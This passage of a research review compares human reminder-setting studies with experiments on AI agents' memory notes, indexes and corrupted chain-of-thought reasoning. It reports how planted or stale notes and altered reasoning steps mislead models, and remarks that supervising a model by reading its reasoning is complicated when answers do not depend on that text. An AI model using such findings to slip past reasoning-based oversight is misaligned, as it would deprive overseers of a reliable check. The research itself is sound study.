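The theorem gives the amount of work required of an agent that follows the index correctly. To test whether a real model would follow it correctly, Mainen asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to look up random four-letter codes by number in a store with ten codes per page.

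*Median number of pages read*

| Codes in the store | Random order | Sorted, no index | Sorted, with index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 500 | 21 | 21 | 1 |

In a sorted store, an agent can open the middle page, rule out half of the store and repeat. GPT-4o-mini lost track of this method in the largest store and did no better than when the pages were in random order. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, needed only 5 pages there, which was still five times as many as with an index. This suggests that a capable model can make up for much of the disadvantage of not having an index.

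Mainen also shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 codes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 94% when it had no index. This corruption test shows that the model was following the index. The codes were still correct, so the model could often recover by searching the other pages.

### Skipping the store

Mainen found a different failure when the store held encyclopedia entries instead of random codes. The entries were one-sentence facts about subjects such as acetylene, which the model's training data would have covered. GPT-4o-mini had to use a two-level index to find a section of the store and then a page within it. With 200 entries, it answered only 27% of questions correctly, and the median number of pages it read was zero. In 22 of 30 attempts, it used up its limit of 100,000 tokens.

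Mainen concludes that the model recognised the material and answered from its weights instead of reading the page. People did something similar when they programmed Gray and Fu's simulated video recorder from half-remembered details. But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the model answered every question correctly when the same 200 entries had a one-level index. The two-level index also worked well with numbers, even for entries the model could easily have guessed, such as "Item 247: 247". Familiarity may cause trouble only when following the index takes an extra step, or ranges of words may be harder for the model to navigate than ranges of numbers. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and Mainen reports the failure only for GPT-4o-mini.

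Models can also rely too much on a memory store. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes that had been correct for earlier tasks. With one memory system, Mem0, notes raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 65.4% to 86.1% when the new question matched the old one. When the new question shared much of the old evidence but needed a different answer, notes lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 62.2%. The harm was greatest at intermediate overlap, where a note looked relevant but some decisive details had changed.

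### Missing, outdated and garbled notes

Removing an agent's notes can slow it down without making it fail. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and passed the unfinished code to a second agent, either alone or with a record of the earlier work. They ran 2,172 handovers, using three models as the second agent. Written notes cut the median number of actions and results in a run by 20% to 46%, but raised the share of solved tasks by only 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points. For two of the three models, chance could explain the gain in solved tasks. Agents without notes could recover much of the missing information by rereading files and rerunning tests. A withdrawal test that measured only success would therefore have missed most of what the notes contributed.

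Other agents have no such fallback. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, includes an agent called Agent-S2 that keeps both a summary of its current task and tips from earlier ones. Without the tips, its success rate within three attempts fell from 45% to 25%. Removing the summary as well cut its overall success rate from 27.5% to 5%. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) removed a single note that a question required, and failures rose by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model. They had chosen questions that depended on the note, so a large effect was expected. The more informative result is that a distorted note raised failures by 84 to 93 points, almost as much as having no note.

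Notes can also become wrong when the world changes. Murshed (*StaleBench*, 2026) filled a store with successive versions of 892 real facts, such as which team an athlete plays for. A search for the current team returned an outdated one first 53% of the time, because old and new notes name the athlete equally clearly. Sorting the closest matches by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time but left the old versions in the results. Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same first note for every test question, but only one had discarded old versions. When the notes had no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 29.5 points between the stores and another's by 65.6.

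Finding the newer note is not always enough either. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly makes an earlier fact obsolete. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for help planning the commute. The best model they tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the update but failed to act on it, or accepted a question that assumed the old fact was still true.

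Errors may also enter when an agent writes its notes. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated days of conversation and had it rewrite its notes every night from a transcript. When Zou put plausible wrong details into 40% of the messages before each rewrite, the agent's recall fell from 76% to 60%. Corrupting the same share of messages with text from *Moby-Dick* had no consistent effect, because the model identified the text as out of place and left it out.

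The wrong details caused errors even when a correct version was available. When the answer appeared in several messages and only some of them were altered, the agent was right 40% of the time with wrong details and 79% of the time with random text. The model could detect that a passage about whales did not belong in a conversation, but it had no similar way to detect a false detail that fitted.

An agent can spoil its notes without outside interference. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports one comparison in which an agent that could only add and delete notes scored 20.8 points higher than one that could also rewrite them. Liu and Zhao tracked notes as Gemma, an open model from Google, repeatedly rewrote them. The share of notes with a changed date or time rose from 8.4% when the model first wrote them to 69.7% by the fourth round. Other conditions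 also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

Whether an agent catches an error in its notes depends on what else it can read. Zhu and colleagues altered notes in runs that had otherwise succeeded. They describe the results without giving rates. When they changed a plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When they changed a confirmed fact later in the run, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. When they changed a fact that the agent had saved before clearing its context, it never recovered.

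An agent that can still search the web could catch this last kind of error by looking the fact up again, but nothing in its context gives it a reason to. Zhu and colleagues call the error undetectable in principle, which is too strong. They propose storing a pointer to the source with every fact, so that the agent can check its notes after a reset.

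## Choosing between a reminder and one's own memory

In the experiments with coloured blocks, people could look again as soon as their memory failed. But people have to set a reminder before they know whether they would forget without it. Their choice therefore depends on a guess about their own memory, as well as on the time and effort the reminder takes.

### Circles with special instructions

In 2015 Gilbert published an online task that lets researchers count these choices. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes how participants see ten numbered circles in a box and drag them to the bottom in order. Before they start, they learn that one or three of the circles must go somewhere else. Circle 3, for example, may have to go to the top. They can keep this in mind or immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge, so that its position reminds them when its turn comes. People do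 the same when they leave a parcel by the front door to remember it in the morning.

People set more reminders when they had three special circles than when they had one, and when a sum interrupted them partway through. They also did worse in these conditions without reminders, so they set more reminders where they needed them more.

The task requires people to remember an instruction for only a few seconds. To check whether it reveals much about remembering appointments or medicines, Gilbert offered participants small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. People who did better with the circles collected more bonuses. The correlation was small, but performance with the circles was a better predictor of who would remember than more traditional laboratory tests were.

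### Putting a price on reminders

In 2020, Gilbert and colleagues introduced the "optimal reminders" version of the task to test whether people set too many reminders, which counting reminders cannot show. Participants earn 10 points for each special circle they get right from memory and fewer points, usually between 1 and 9, for each one they get right with reminders. The value with reminders varies from trial to trial, and participants see it before choosing a method.

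This version is also harder. The screen shows six circles at a time, and a new one appears whenever a participant removes one. A special circle appears in the colour of the edge where it belongs, then fades to yellow after two seconds. With ten special circles in a trial, people typically get 50% to 60% right from memory and 90% to 100% with reminders.

On some trials the computer makes participants use one method or the other, which shows how accurate they are with each. Their break-even offer is then

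break-even offer = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

Suppose someone gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory earns them an average of 6 points per special circle, so reminders are worth taking from 6 points up. The researchers then look at the person's choices and estimate the offer at which they actually switch to reminders. The difference is the reminder bias:

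reminder bias = break-even offer − actual switching point

If this person already switches at 4 points, their reminder bias is 2. Each time they accept an offer of 4 points on a trial with ten special circles, they earn 40 points when they could have expected 60. A negative bias would mean they use reminders too little.

Someone with a worse memory can set more reminders without being more biased. A person who gets only 40% right from memory and switches to reminders at 4 points has a bias of zero. In one study, older adults set more reminders than younger adults, but they also had worse memories and showed no significant bias in either direction. The younger adults used too many reminders for how well they remembered.

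Studies with this task usually find a positive average bias. For example, Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested 82 people who received no training. The participants' break-even offer averaged 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06, a bias of 1.60.

### Confidence and ability

One possible reason is that people underestimate their memory. In another study from 2015, Gilbert had participants do the circle task without reminders and judge how well they could do it, then let them set reminders. Those who had remembered less set more reminders. Less confident participants also set more, independently of how well they had remembered. In one experiment, confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = −0.01) but still predicted how many reminders people set.

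These participants knew about reminders because the experimenter had explained them. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, tested whether confidence also matters when people have to think of using reminders themselves. They told about half of their 363 participants how to set reminders. They told the others a cover story about having to "charge" the circles by dragging them across a battery, which showed that the circles could be moved without explaining that moving them could serve as a reminder. People without instructions set fewer reminders, but in both groups less confident participants set more, regardless of how well they actually remembered.

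Confidence also predicts whether people consult something they have already saved. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) had participants study lists of 40 word pairs and save up to 20 pairs from each list on a computer. In the first experiment, participants saved 75% of the pairs with unrelated words and 15% of the pairs with related ones. They then saw the first word of each pair and had to type the second. A correct answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half of the trials, participants could give up 3 points for help, which showed them the first two letters of the missing word if they had saved the pair.

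A correct answer was worth 40 points more than a wrong one. If a hint raises the chance of a correct answer by h, it therefore brings in an average of 40 × h points. It is worth buying when

40 × h > 3, or h > 0.075

so even a hint that helped by 8 percentage points was a good buy.

In three further experiments, participants also rated their confidence before each answer. Less confident people asked for help more often, even when the researchers controlled for how much they remembered without hints. The correlations were −0.66, −0.51 and −0.43. In the last experiment the computer saved every pair, so doubts about which pairs it had saved cannot explain the result.

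However, Hu and colleagues measured memory and analysed confidence on different word pairs. If the memory measurement was imprecise, some of the apparent effect of confidence may have come from differences in memory. This objection applies less to Gilbert's experiment with the near-zero correlation, because confidence there barely predicted accuracy.

### Changing what people believe

These results do not prove that low confidence causes people to use reminders. In 2020 Gilbert and colleagues tested this by changing people's confidence. They gave some participants easier practice trials than others, and described the same performance either as "excellent work" or as leaving "room for improvement". Easier practice and praise made people more confident without improving their memory, and these people relied less on reminders.

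Other attempts changed beliefs without changing behaviour. Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, gave 159 students three memory tests. After each test, they told one group that it had done better than nearly 80% of other students, told a second that it had done worse than nearly 80%, and gave a third no feedback. The feedback was invented, but it shifted students' expectations for the next test in the same direction.

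That next test was a pattern-copying task like Gray and colleagues', with twelve coloured squares. Students who believed they had poor memories opened the model 5.4 times per pattern, and those who believed they had good ones opened it 5.1 times, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups placed an average of 3.3 squares correctly after the first look. The groups differed much more in how they described what they had done. Of those who chose one answer, 77% of the students who believed they had poor memories and 45% of those who believed they had good ones reported looking often instead of memorizing a lot.

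Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that general beliefs about one's memory matter less than experience with the task. The 2020 feedback was about the circle task, while the invented scores were about other tests. When people had to choose may also have mattered. People who copy a pattern find out within seconds whether they remember the next square, and can look again if they don't. They have less need for a general opinion of their memory than someone who must choose a method for a whole trial in advance.

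This doesn't explain why training with the circles themselves has sometimes failed too. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, had 58 people predict their accuracy before each of nine trials. After each trial, the computer showed them their actual accuracy and whether their prediction had been too high or too low. Another 58 people did the same trials without predictions or feedback. The untrained group later underestimated its memory by 16 percentage points, while the trained group had no significant bias in its predictions. But the trained group's reminder bias was 1.64, compared with 1.16 for the untrained group. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the training was supposed to lower the bias, not raise it.

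Ngai and Gilbert tried again with a shorter, more sensitive version of the task and a £1 bonus for participants who scored in the top half. Five trials of predictions and feedback were enough to lower the average reminder bias, which was 0.81 with this training and 1.60 without it.

A second experiment, with 416 people, tested which part of the training mattered. The table also shows how far people's switching points were, on average, from their break-even offers, regardless of whether they used too many reminders or too few.

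*Reminder use after different kinds of training, in points*

| Training | Average reminder bias | Average distance from break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Predictions only | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| Predictions and actual score | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Predictions, actual score and a statement of the error | 1.13 | 1.99 |

The full training did not reduce the average bias this time, but people who saw their actual scores switched closer to their break-even offers. Such an improvement can leave the average unchanged because opposite errors cancel out. If one person switches 3 points too early and another 3 points too late, their average bias is zero, and it stays at zero if training corrects both errors.

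The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. Ngai and Gilbert had not registered the distance measure as an outcome before the second experiment, and the overall difference between the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even the trained groups were almost two points from their break-even offers on average.

People can also have accurate beliefs about their memory and not act on them. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes a study in which children under nine knew that they would forget more with three special circles than with one, but set reminders equally often either way. Children aged eleven and over set many more reminders when they had three.

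### Overconfident people who still want reminders

Underconfidence is not the only cause of the reminder bias. In the 2020 experiment on praise and practice, participants who received both easy trials and positive feedback overestimated their memory, which alone would have led them to use too few reminders. They still used too many, although their bias was smaller than that of other participants.

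We can estimate how much bias people's beliefs should produce by putting their predicted accuracy into the break-even formula. Just before choosing, Engeler and Gilbert's untrained participants expected to get 34.1% right from memory and 88.3% with reminders, so they should have switched at 10 × 34.1 ÷ 88.3 = 3.87 points. Their actual accuracy was 50.2% and 96.3%, which puts the break-even offer at 5.22. Their beliefs should therefore have produced a bias of about 1.35 points. The table shows the same comparison for four groups. Ngai and Gilbert did not ask people how well they would do with reminders, so for their groups the calculation assumes that people would have predicted this correctly.

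*Reminder bias expected from beliefs alone, and bias observed*

| Group | Bonus for a high score | Expected bias | Observed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engeler and Gilbert, untrained | No | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Engeler and Gilbert, trained | No | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, first experiment, untrained | Yes | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Ngai and Gilbert, first experiment, trained | Yes | 1.1 | 0.8 |

These are rough calculations from group averages, and each figure could easily be off by a few tenths of a point. In three of the groups, mistaken beliefs are enough to explain the whole bias. They explain none of it in the trained group without a bonus, whose members slightly overestimated their memory and still switched much too early.

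Sachdeva and Gilbert proposed that people also use reminders to avoid the mental effort of remembering. They tested this by paying participants according to their scores. Payment gives no reason to change to people who choose reminders only because they underestimate their memory, since they already believe reminders earn more points. But it gives people who know that memory would earn more, and find it tiring, a reason to make the effort. Payment reduced the reminder bias without eliminating it, as expected if both avoiding effort and underestimating memory contribute to the bias.

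Payment might also make people work out the better option more carefully, so the result does not establish that they were avoiding effort. Engeler and Gilbert mention that people may also prefer a steady score to a higher but less predictable one, or may want to avoid the embarrassment of making mistakes. The results in the table are also hard to explain by effort. The untrained group without a bonus had as much reason to avoid effort as the trained group, but its bias was no larger than its members' beliefs would produce.

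Whatever the additional motive is, it can't be very strong, because the average bias disappeared in another experiment from 2020, when Gilbert and colleagues advised participants which method was likely to earn them more points.

Habit also affects the choice. In the first half of an experiment, Scarampi and Gilbert made some people use reminders and others use their own memory. When both groups could choose in the second half, they tended to keep using the method they had been assigned. Similarly, people who had copied patterns with a delay kept memorizing after the delay ended.

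### Reminders that take more clicks

Setting reminders takes effort too, though the effort is physical. *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* (Chiu and Gilbert, 2023) reports two experiments, with 52 people each, that increased this effort. Each trial had two, four or six special circles. In the first experiment's high-effort condition, a window popped up after each reminder, and participants had to close it five times before they could continue. This meant up to 10 extra clicks with two special circles and up to 30 with six. In the second experiment, they had to close the window 15 times, but only after the first reminder in each trial.

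*Share of special circles for which people set a reminder*

| Special circles | Experiment 1, no extra clicks | Experiment 1, extra clicks | Experiment 2, no extra clicks | Experiment 2, extra clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 12% | 48% | 27% |
| 4 | 69% | 19% | 78% | 45% |
| 6 | 84% | 38% | 91% | 68% |

People set fewer reminders in every case when setting one took extra clicks. With six special circles, they also made more mistakes as a result. When there were only two special circles, people in the first experiment remembered 96% of them without help. They still set reminders for 41% of them when this was easy, although the reminders did not measurably improve their accuracy.

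Extra clicks reduced reminder use most when there were four special circles. In the second experiment, the drop was 34 percentage points with four circles, compared with 21 with two and 23 with six. Chiu and Gilbert had expected the largest drop with two, when people need reminders least. They suggest that people are most sensitive to effort when they are unsure which method is better, which is more likely with four circles than with two, when memory is clearly good enough, or six, when it clearly isn't.

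The researchers advise caution about the peak, since they had not planned the analysis that revealed it. The peak also depends on how one measures the drop. As a share of the reminders that people set when it was easy, the drop in the second experiment was about 44% with two circles, 43% with four and 25% with six. In the first experiment, it was about 71%, 72% and 55%. By this measure, the drop has no clear peak in the middle, and effort matters least when people have the most to remember, which is closer to the original prediction.

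Less confident people set more reminders in the second experiment (r = −0.47), but the correlation in the first was weak enough to be due to chance (r = −0.16). An experiment with only 52 participants can easily miss a moderate correlation.

### Weighing the value of remembering

Many of these findings fit the model in Gilbert's *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), in which people weigh the value of remembering something against the room it takes up in memory or the small effort of setting a reminder. Gilbert also uses this trade-off to explain why remembering feels effortful and setting a reminder doesn't, since only remembering uses up limited room in memory.

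In an invented example, someone has four things to remember, two worth 10 points each and two worth 3 points each. They can hold two items in memory, with an 80% chance of remembering each. Reminders always work, but each one reduces the score by 1 point.

*Four ways to remember four things*

| Plan | Expected reward | Cost of reminders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the valuable items, no reminders | 16 | 0 | 16 |
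| Remember the valuable items, reminders for the others | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Reminders for all four | 26 | 4 | 22 |
| Reminders for the valuable items, remember the others | 24.8 | 2 | 22.8 |

The best plan is to set reminders for the valuable items and use memory for the rest, because a reminder is safer than memory and forgetting a valuable item is a bigger loss.

Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023), in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that participants preferred to set reminders for high-value items. They then remembered low-value items better as well, even when they had set reminders only for the high-value ones, which suggests that the reminders had freed room in memory. If the reminders fail, however, people may remember mainly the low-value items.

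Gilbert's simulations reproduce this preference. They also reproduce the findings that setting reminders for some items improves memory for the others, and that this benefit shrinks when reminders are unreliable. Someone who doesn't trust a reminder has to keep the item in mind anyway, so the reminder frees less memory for other items.

The simulations also produce the greatest sensitivity to effort at intermediate difficulty. A simpler calculation, for a single item and a perfect reminder, shows why this could happen. Setting the reminder pays off when

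value of the item × chance of forgetting it > cost of the reminder

If remembering an item earns 10 points and using a reminder deducts 1 point, the reminder is worth using when the chance of forgetting is above 10%. If the deduction rises to 4 points, the chance has to be above 40%. The larger deduction therefore changes the decision only for items that the person has a 10% to 40% chance of forgetting.

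Under this account, confidence can affect the choice because people can only act on their own estimate of how likely they are to forget. Someone who remembers 60% of items but expects to remember 40% will give up too much for reminders, even if they weigh the benefits and drawbacks perfectly.

Most of the findings the model was designed to explain already existed, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. One of those findings is also disputed. In the simulations, people with poorer memories set more reminders, as they did in the 2020 study. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, tested this with 114 people who heard lists of two to ten letters and could write them down if they wished. They published their plan in advance and found no greater tendency to write among people with poorer memories, possibly because pen and paper were already at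 hand. When writing takes almost no effort, even people with good memories have little reason not to do it.

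## Putting an error into a model's written reasoning

People who doubt their memory set more reminders, even when the doubt is unfounded. A language model, by contrast, usually writes out its reasoning whatever the question, because its training or instructions lead it to, but how much its answer depends on that reasoning can vary. If models resemble people here, their answers should depend most on the written reasoning when the question is hard for them.

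A corruption test, which puts an error into a model's written reasoning, can show whether the model relies on that reasoning. The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham and colleagues also found that removing the written reasoning changed answers to addition problems less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

### One altered step

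Jia and Mu began with questions that the small model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In one example, a woman has five apples and buys more. They changed the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12." The model can then respond in three ways.

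*Three responses to the altered step*

| Response | How the text continues | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | "So she has 8 apples total." | 8 |
| Corrects the error | "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7." | 8 |
| Follows the error | "She now has 12 apples." | 12 |

The arithmetic in the altered step is correct, since 5 + 7 is 12. The step conflicts only with the question, so the model has to reread the question, which is still in its context, to find the error.

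Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic, classified the continuations that simple rules could not. Ignoring the error was hard to distinguish from correcting it. Among continuations with right answers, the share that Haiku classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The share that followed the error stayed the same, because every wrong final answer counted as following.

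### More followed errors on harder questions

Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma on three sets of questions. In the table, accuracy means the share of questions Gemma got right before anyone altered its reasoning.

*Gemma-2-9B's responses to planted errors*

| Questions | Accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
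| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed more errors where it was less accurate to begin with. Jia and Mu point out that this complicates supervising a model by reading its reasoning. An error in the text may be a false alarm on easy questions, because the answer doesn't depend on it. On hard questions, the answer depends more on the text, but the model may act on a wrong step before a supervisor can intervene.

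However, the three sets differ in the type of error as well as in difficulty. In school mathematics, the researchers changed numbers and arithmetic signs. In the other two sets, they planted false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The low figure for school mathematics could therefore mean that altered numbers are easy to resist.

To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations. They inserted verbal errors in the written reasoning for school mathematics and altered numbers in the reasoning for multistep arithmetic, a task of long calculations from the hard-reasoning set.

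*Share of continuations that followed the error*

| Planted error | School mathematics | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed both types of error more often on the harder task. It rarely followed verbal errors in school mathematics, so weak errors can't explain the low rate there. The size of the error hardly mattered. Gemma followed 6% to 9% of the errors in school mathematics and 65% to 68% in multistep arithmetic, whether the researchers added one to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added three.

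Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations, using the difficulty and type of error to predict whether Gemma would follow it. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the improvement in prediction and type for 0.8%. These percentages are shares of what the two factors explained together, so they don't measure how much of Gemma's behaviour neither factor explains.

The type of error can still matter. In multistep arithmetic, altering a number instead of adding a false statement raised the share from 18.6% to 64.5%, a larger increase than difficulty produced among verbal errors. On two other tasks from the hard-reasoning set, which involve logic and counting, altered numbers did slightly less harm than false statements. These opposite effects partly cancel in an overall figure. Jia and Mu's explanation is that an altered number does harm only when the rest of the calculation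 uses it.

The knowledge questions also allow a comparison across 29 subjects, since all have four options and the same types of planted error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu regard this spread as their cleanest evidence.

### Followed errors and fresh mistakes

A planted error may not be the cause of a wrong answer that follows it. Cutting the reasoning short makes the model redo part of the problem, and on a hard question it may fail the second time. Jia and Mu kept only questions that Gemma had first answered correctly, but Gemma may have gotten some of the hard ones right by luck.

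A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Gemma either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options. In college mathematics, it would reach its accuracy of 36% by knowing about 15% of the answers and guessing the rest:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.36

Guesses would then make up about 59% of its correct answers. If an altered step made Gemma guess again, three quarters of those guessed answers would become wrong. That alone would turn 44% of the originally correct answers wrong, compared with the 52% that Jia and Mu counted as following the error. In high-school psychology, the same calculation gives about 2%, compared with 7.5%. The assumption is crude because an answer can be partly a guess, but the calculation shows that new mistakes could produce much of the difference between subjects.

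Fresh mistakes can't explain all the wrong answers, because the content of the planted step made a difference. On knowledge questions, confident claims for a wrong option led to wrong answers 31.0% of the time, while steps that denied a factual premise did so only 8.5% of the time. If fresh mistakes are equally common after both kinds of step, they account for at most 8.5 of the 31.0 points, and the claim itself accounts for at least 22.5. On hard reasoning, the rates were 43.8% and 32.4%, so under the same assumption the claim accounts for at least 11.4 points. The true effect may be larger in both sets, but this comparison gives no evidence that it is larger on hard reasoning than on knowledge questions.

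In the first of two checks, Jia and Mu measured how many of the words and numbers they had introduced reappeared in the continuation. In school mathematics, the share was 37.6% when the answer was wrong and 27.4% when Gemma had ignored the error. On hard reasoning questions, it was 1.7% and 0.8%. The share was higher for wrong answers in every case, as expected, but by less than one percentage point on the hard reasoning questions, where the concern about new mistakes is greatest. Verbal errors consist mostly of common words, so this check may be too crude to detect much there.

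Second, two people independently classified 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether Gemma had followed the error. But their instructions were to count every wrong answer as following the error, so they could agree perfectly without knowing what had caused the wrong answers.

The annotators did find a scoring problem. Of 35 hard-reasoning continuations that the software had marked as following the error, 14 had the right answer, usually because the software had counted a stray letter "A" as the model's choice. If 40% of all the marked hard-reasoning continuations are false alarms, the true figure for hard reasoning is about 25% instead of 40.9%, barely above the 22.3% for knowledge questions. In a small random sample, the annotators found wrong answers in 6 of 25 continuations for hard reasoning, 4 of 27 for knowledge questions and none of 8 for school mathematics. The order is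 the same as before, but the samples are too small to establish it.

The 64.5% figure for multistep arithmetic is probably less prone to this problem because the software compared numbers there, but the annotators did not check any of those continuations.

Letting the model continue from sound reasoning as well is a more direct way to separate followed errors from fresh mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, ranging from one with about 3 billion weights to GPT-5.2. They gave each model the opening steps of solutions to school mathematics problems, once intact and once with an error. A false equation reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and large models' accuracy by much less. Because all the models worked on the same kind of problem, the result supports the idea that a model's ability, relative to the problem, affects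 how far an error carries through its reasoning. It also suggests that findings from models of Gemma's size will overstate how often a much stronger model follows an error in school mathematics. The experiments don't show whether a strong model behaves like Gemma on problems at the limit of its own ability.

### When the model has learned to reason at length

Jia and Mu repeated their experiment with two other small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary chat model like Gemma. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that developed its long reasoning through reinforcement learning.

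*Accuracy before the error, and share of errors followed*

| Questions | Llama: accuracy | Llama: followed | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge questions | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors on every set. DeepSeek also followed more errors where it was less accurate, but it followed far fewer overall than its accuracy would suggest. Jia and Mu attribute DeepSeek's low figures to self-checking learned through reinforcement learning.

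There are other possible reasons. A DeepSeek model thinks at length before writing out a solution, and Jia and Mu planted their errors in the solution, by which point the model had normally settled on an answer. If its earlier thinking was still in the context, it could read the correct steps above the error, which also helped Qwen in Garcia's experiment. Jia and Mu also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which changed the mix of questions. The model's accuracy in school mathematics was 38.5%, far below the figure of about 85% in published tests, probably because Jia and Mu always took its most likely next token instead of sampling. Its accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how hard the questions were for it.

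In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models trained to reason at length, the largest with 32 billion weights. The models usually recovered, and the larger ones did so more reliably. But the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, which excluded the hard questions on which Jia and Mu saw models follow errors most often.

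Early changes did more harm than late ones. This matches Jia and Mu's experiment, in which Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content also made the models less accurate. The rewording tended to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait", which often come before a correction. Some of the harm in corruption tests like Jia and Mu's may therefore come from disturbing the text rather than from the error itself.

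Irrelevant text and errors also sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning, so a model that recovers and gets the right answer may still have done considerable extra work because of the error.

Models may overcome planted errors more easily than their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of three DeepSeek models. In 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems, the thinking ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one case, the thinking arrived at $20 and the model then correctly answered $18. The models made explicit corrections in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 43% for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

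When the models made errors in their thinking without interference, their final answers rarely corrected them. The largest DeepSeek model reached a wrong result in its thinking on 5.5% of the school problems, and it still gave the right answer in about one in eleven of those cases (0.5% of all the school problems). One would expect this if planted errors usually land in problems the model can solve, while its own errors occur mostly in problems it can't. A corruption test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will correct its own mistakes.

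Models with this training do seem better at recovering before they finish thinking, though the advantage depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares them with ordinary chat models on attempts that contained at least one detected failure. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they still reached the right answer in 40.8% of such attempts, against 17.8% for the chat models. On a set of mathematical questions about pictures, they did so in 45.9%, against 47.5% for the chat models.

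### Doubt and ability

Gemma's answers depend more on its text where Gemma is less able, much as people set reminders when they expect to forget. But confidence predicted people's reminder use even when it had almost no relation to how well they remembered. Jia and Mu measured only Gemma's ability. They didn't ask Gemma how sure it was, and Gemma had no choice about whether to write. A model that couldn't get the answer any other way would follow its text whether or not it had any estimate of its own ability.

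Experiments in which models do report their confidence give little reason to assume such an estimate. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after every step. Each model's average stated confidence at its first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

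Theron then changed the stated confidence at those steps. Lowering it from 95% to 10% led the models to reach the right answer more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Low confidence at a correct step cut the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. So written doubt changes what these models do next, much as praise and easy practice changed how many reminders people set, but the models lacked doubt at the steps where it would have helped.

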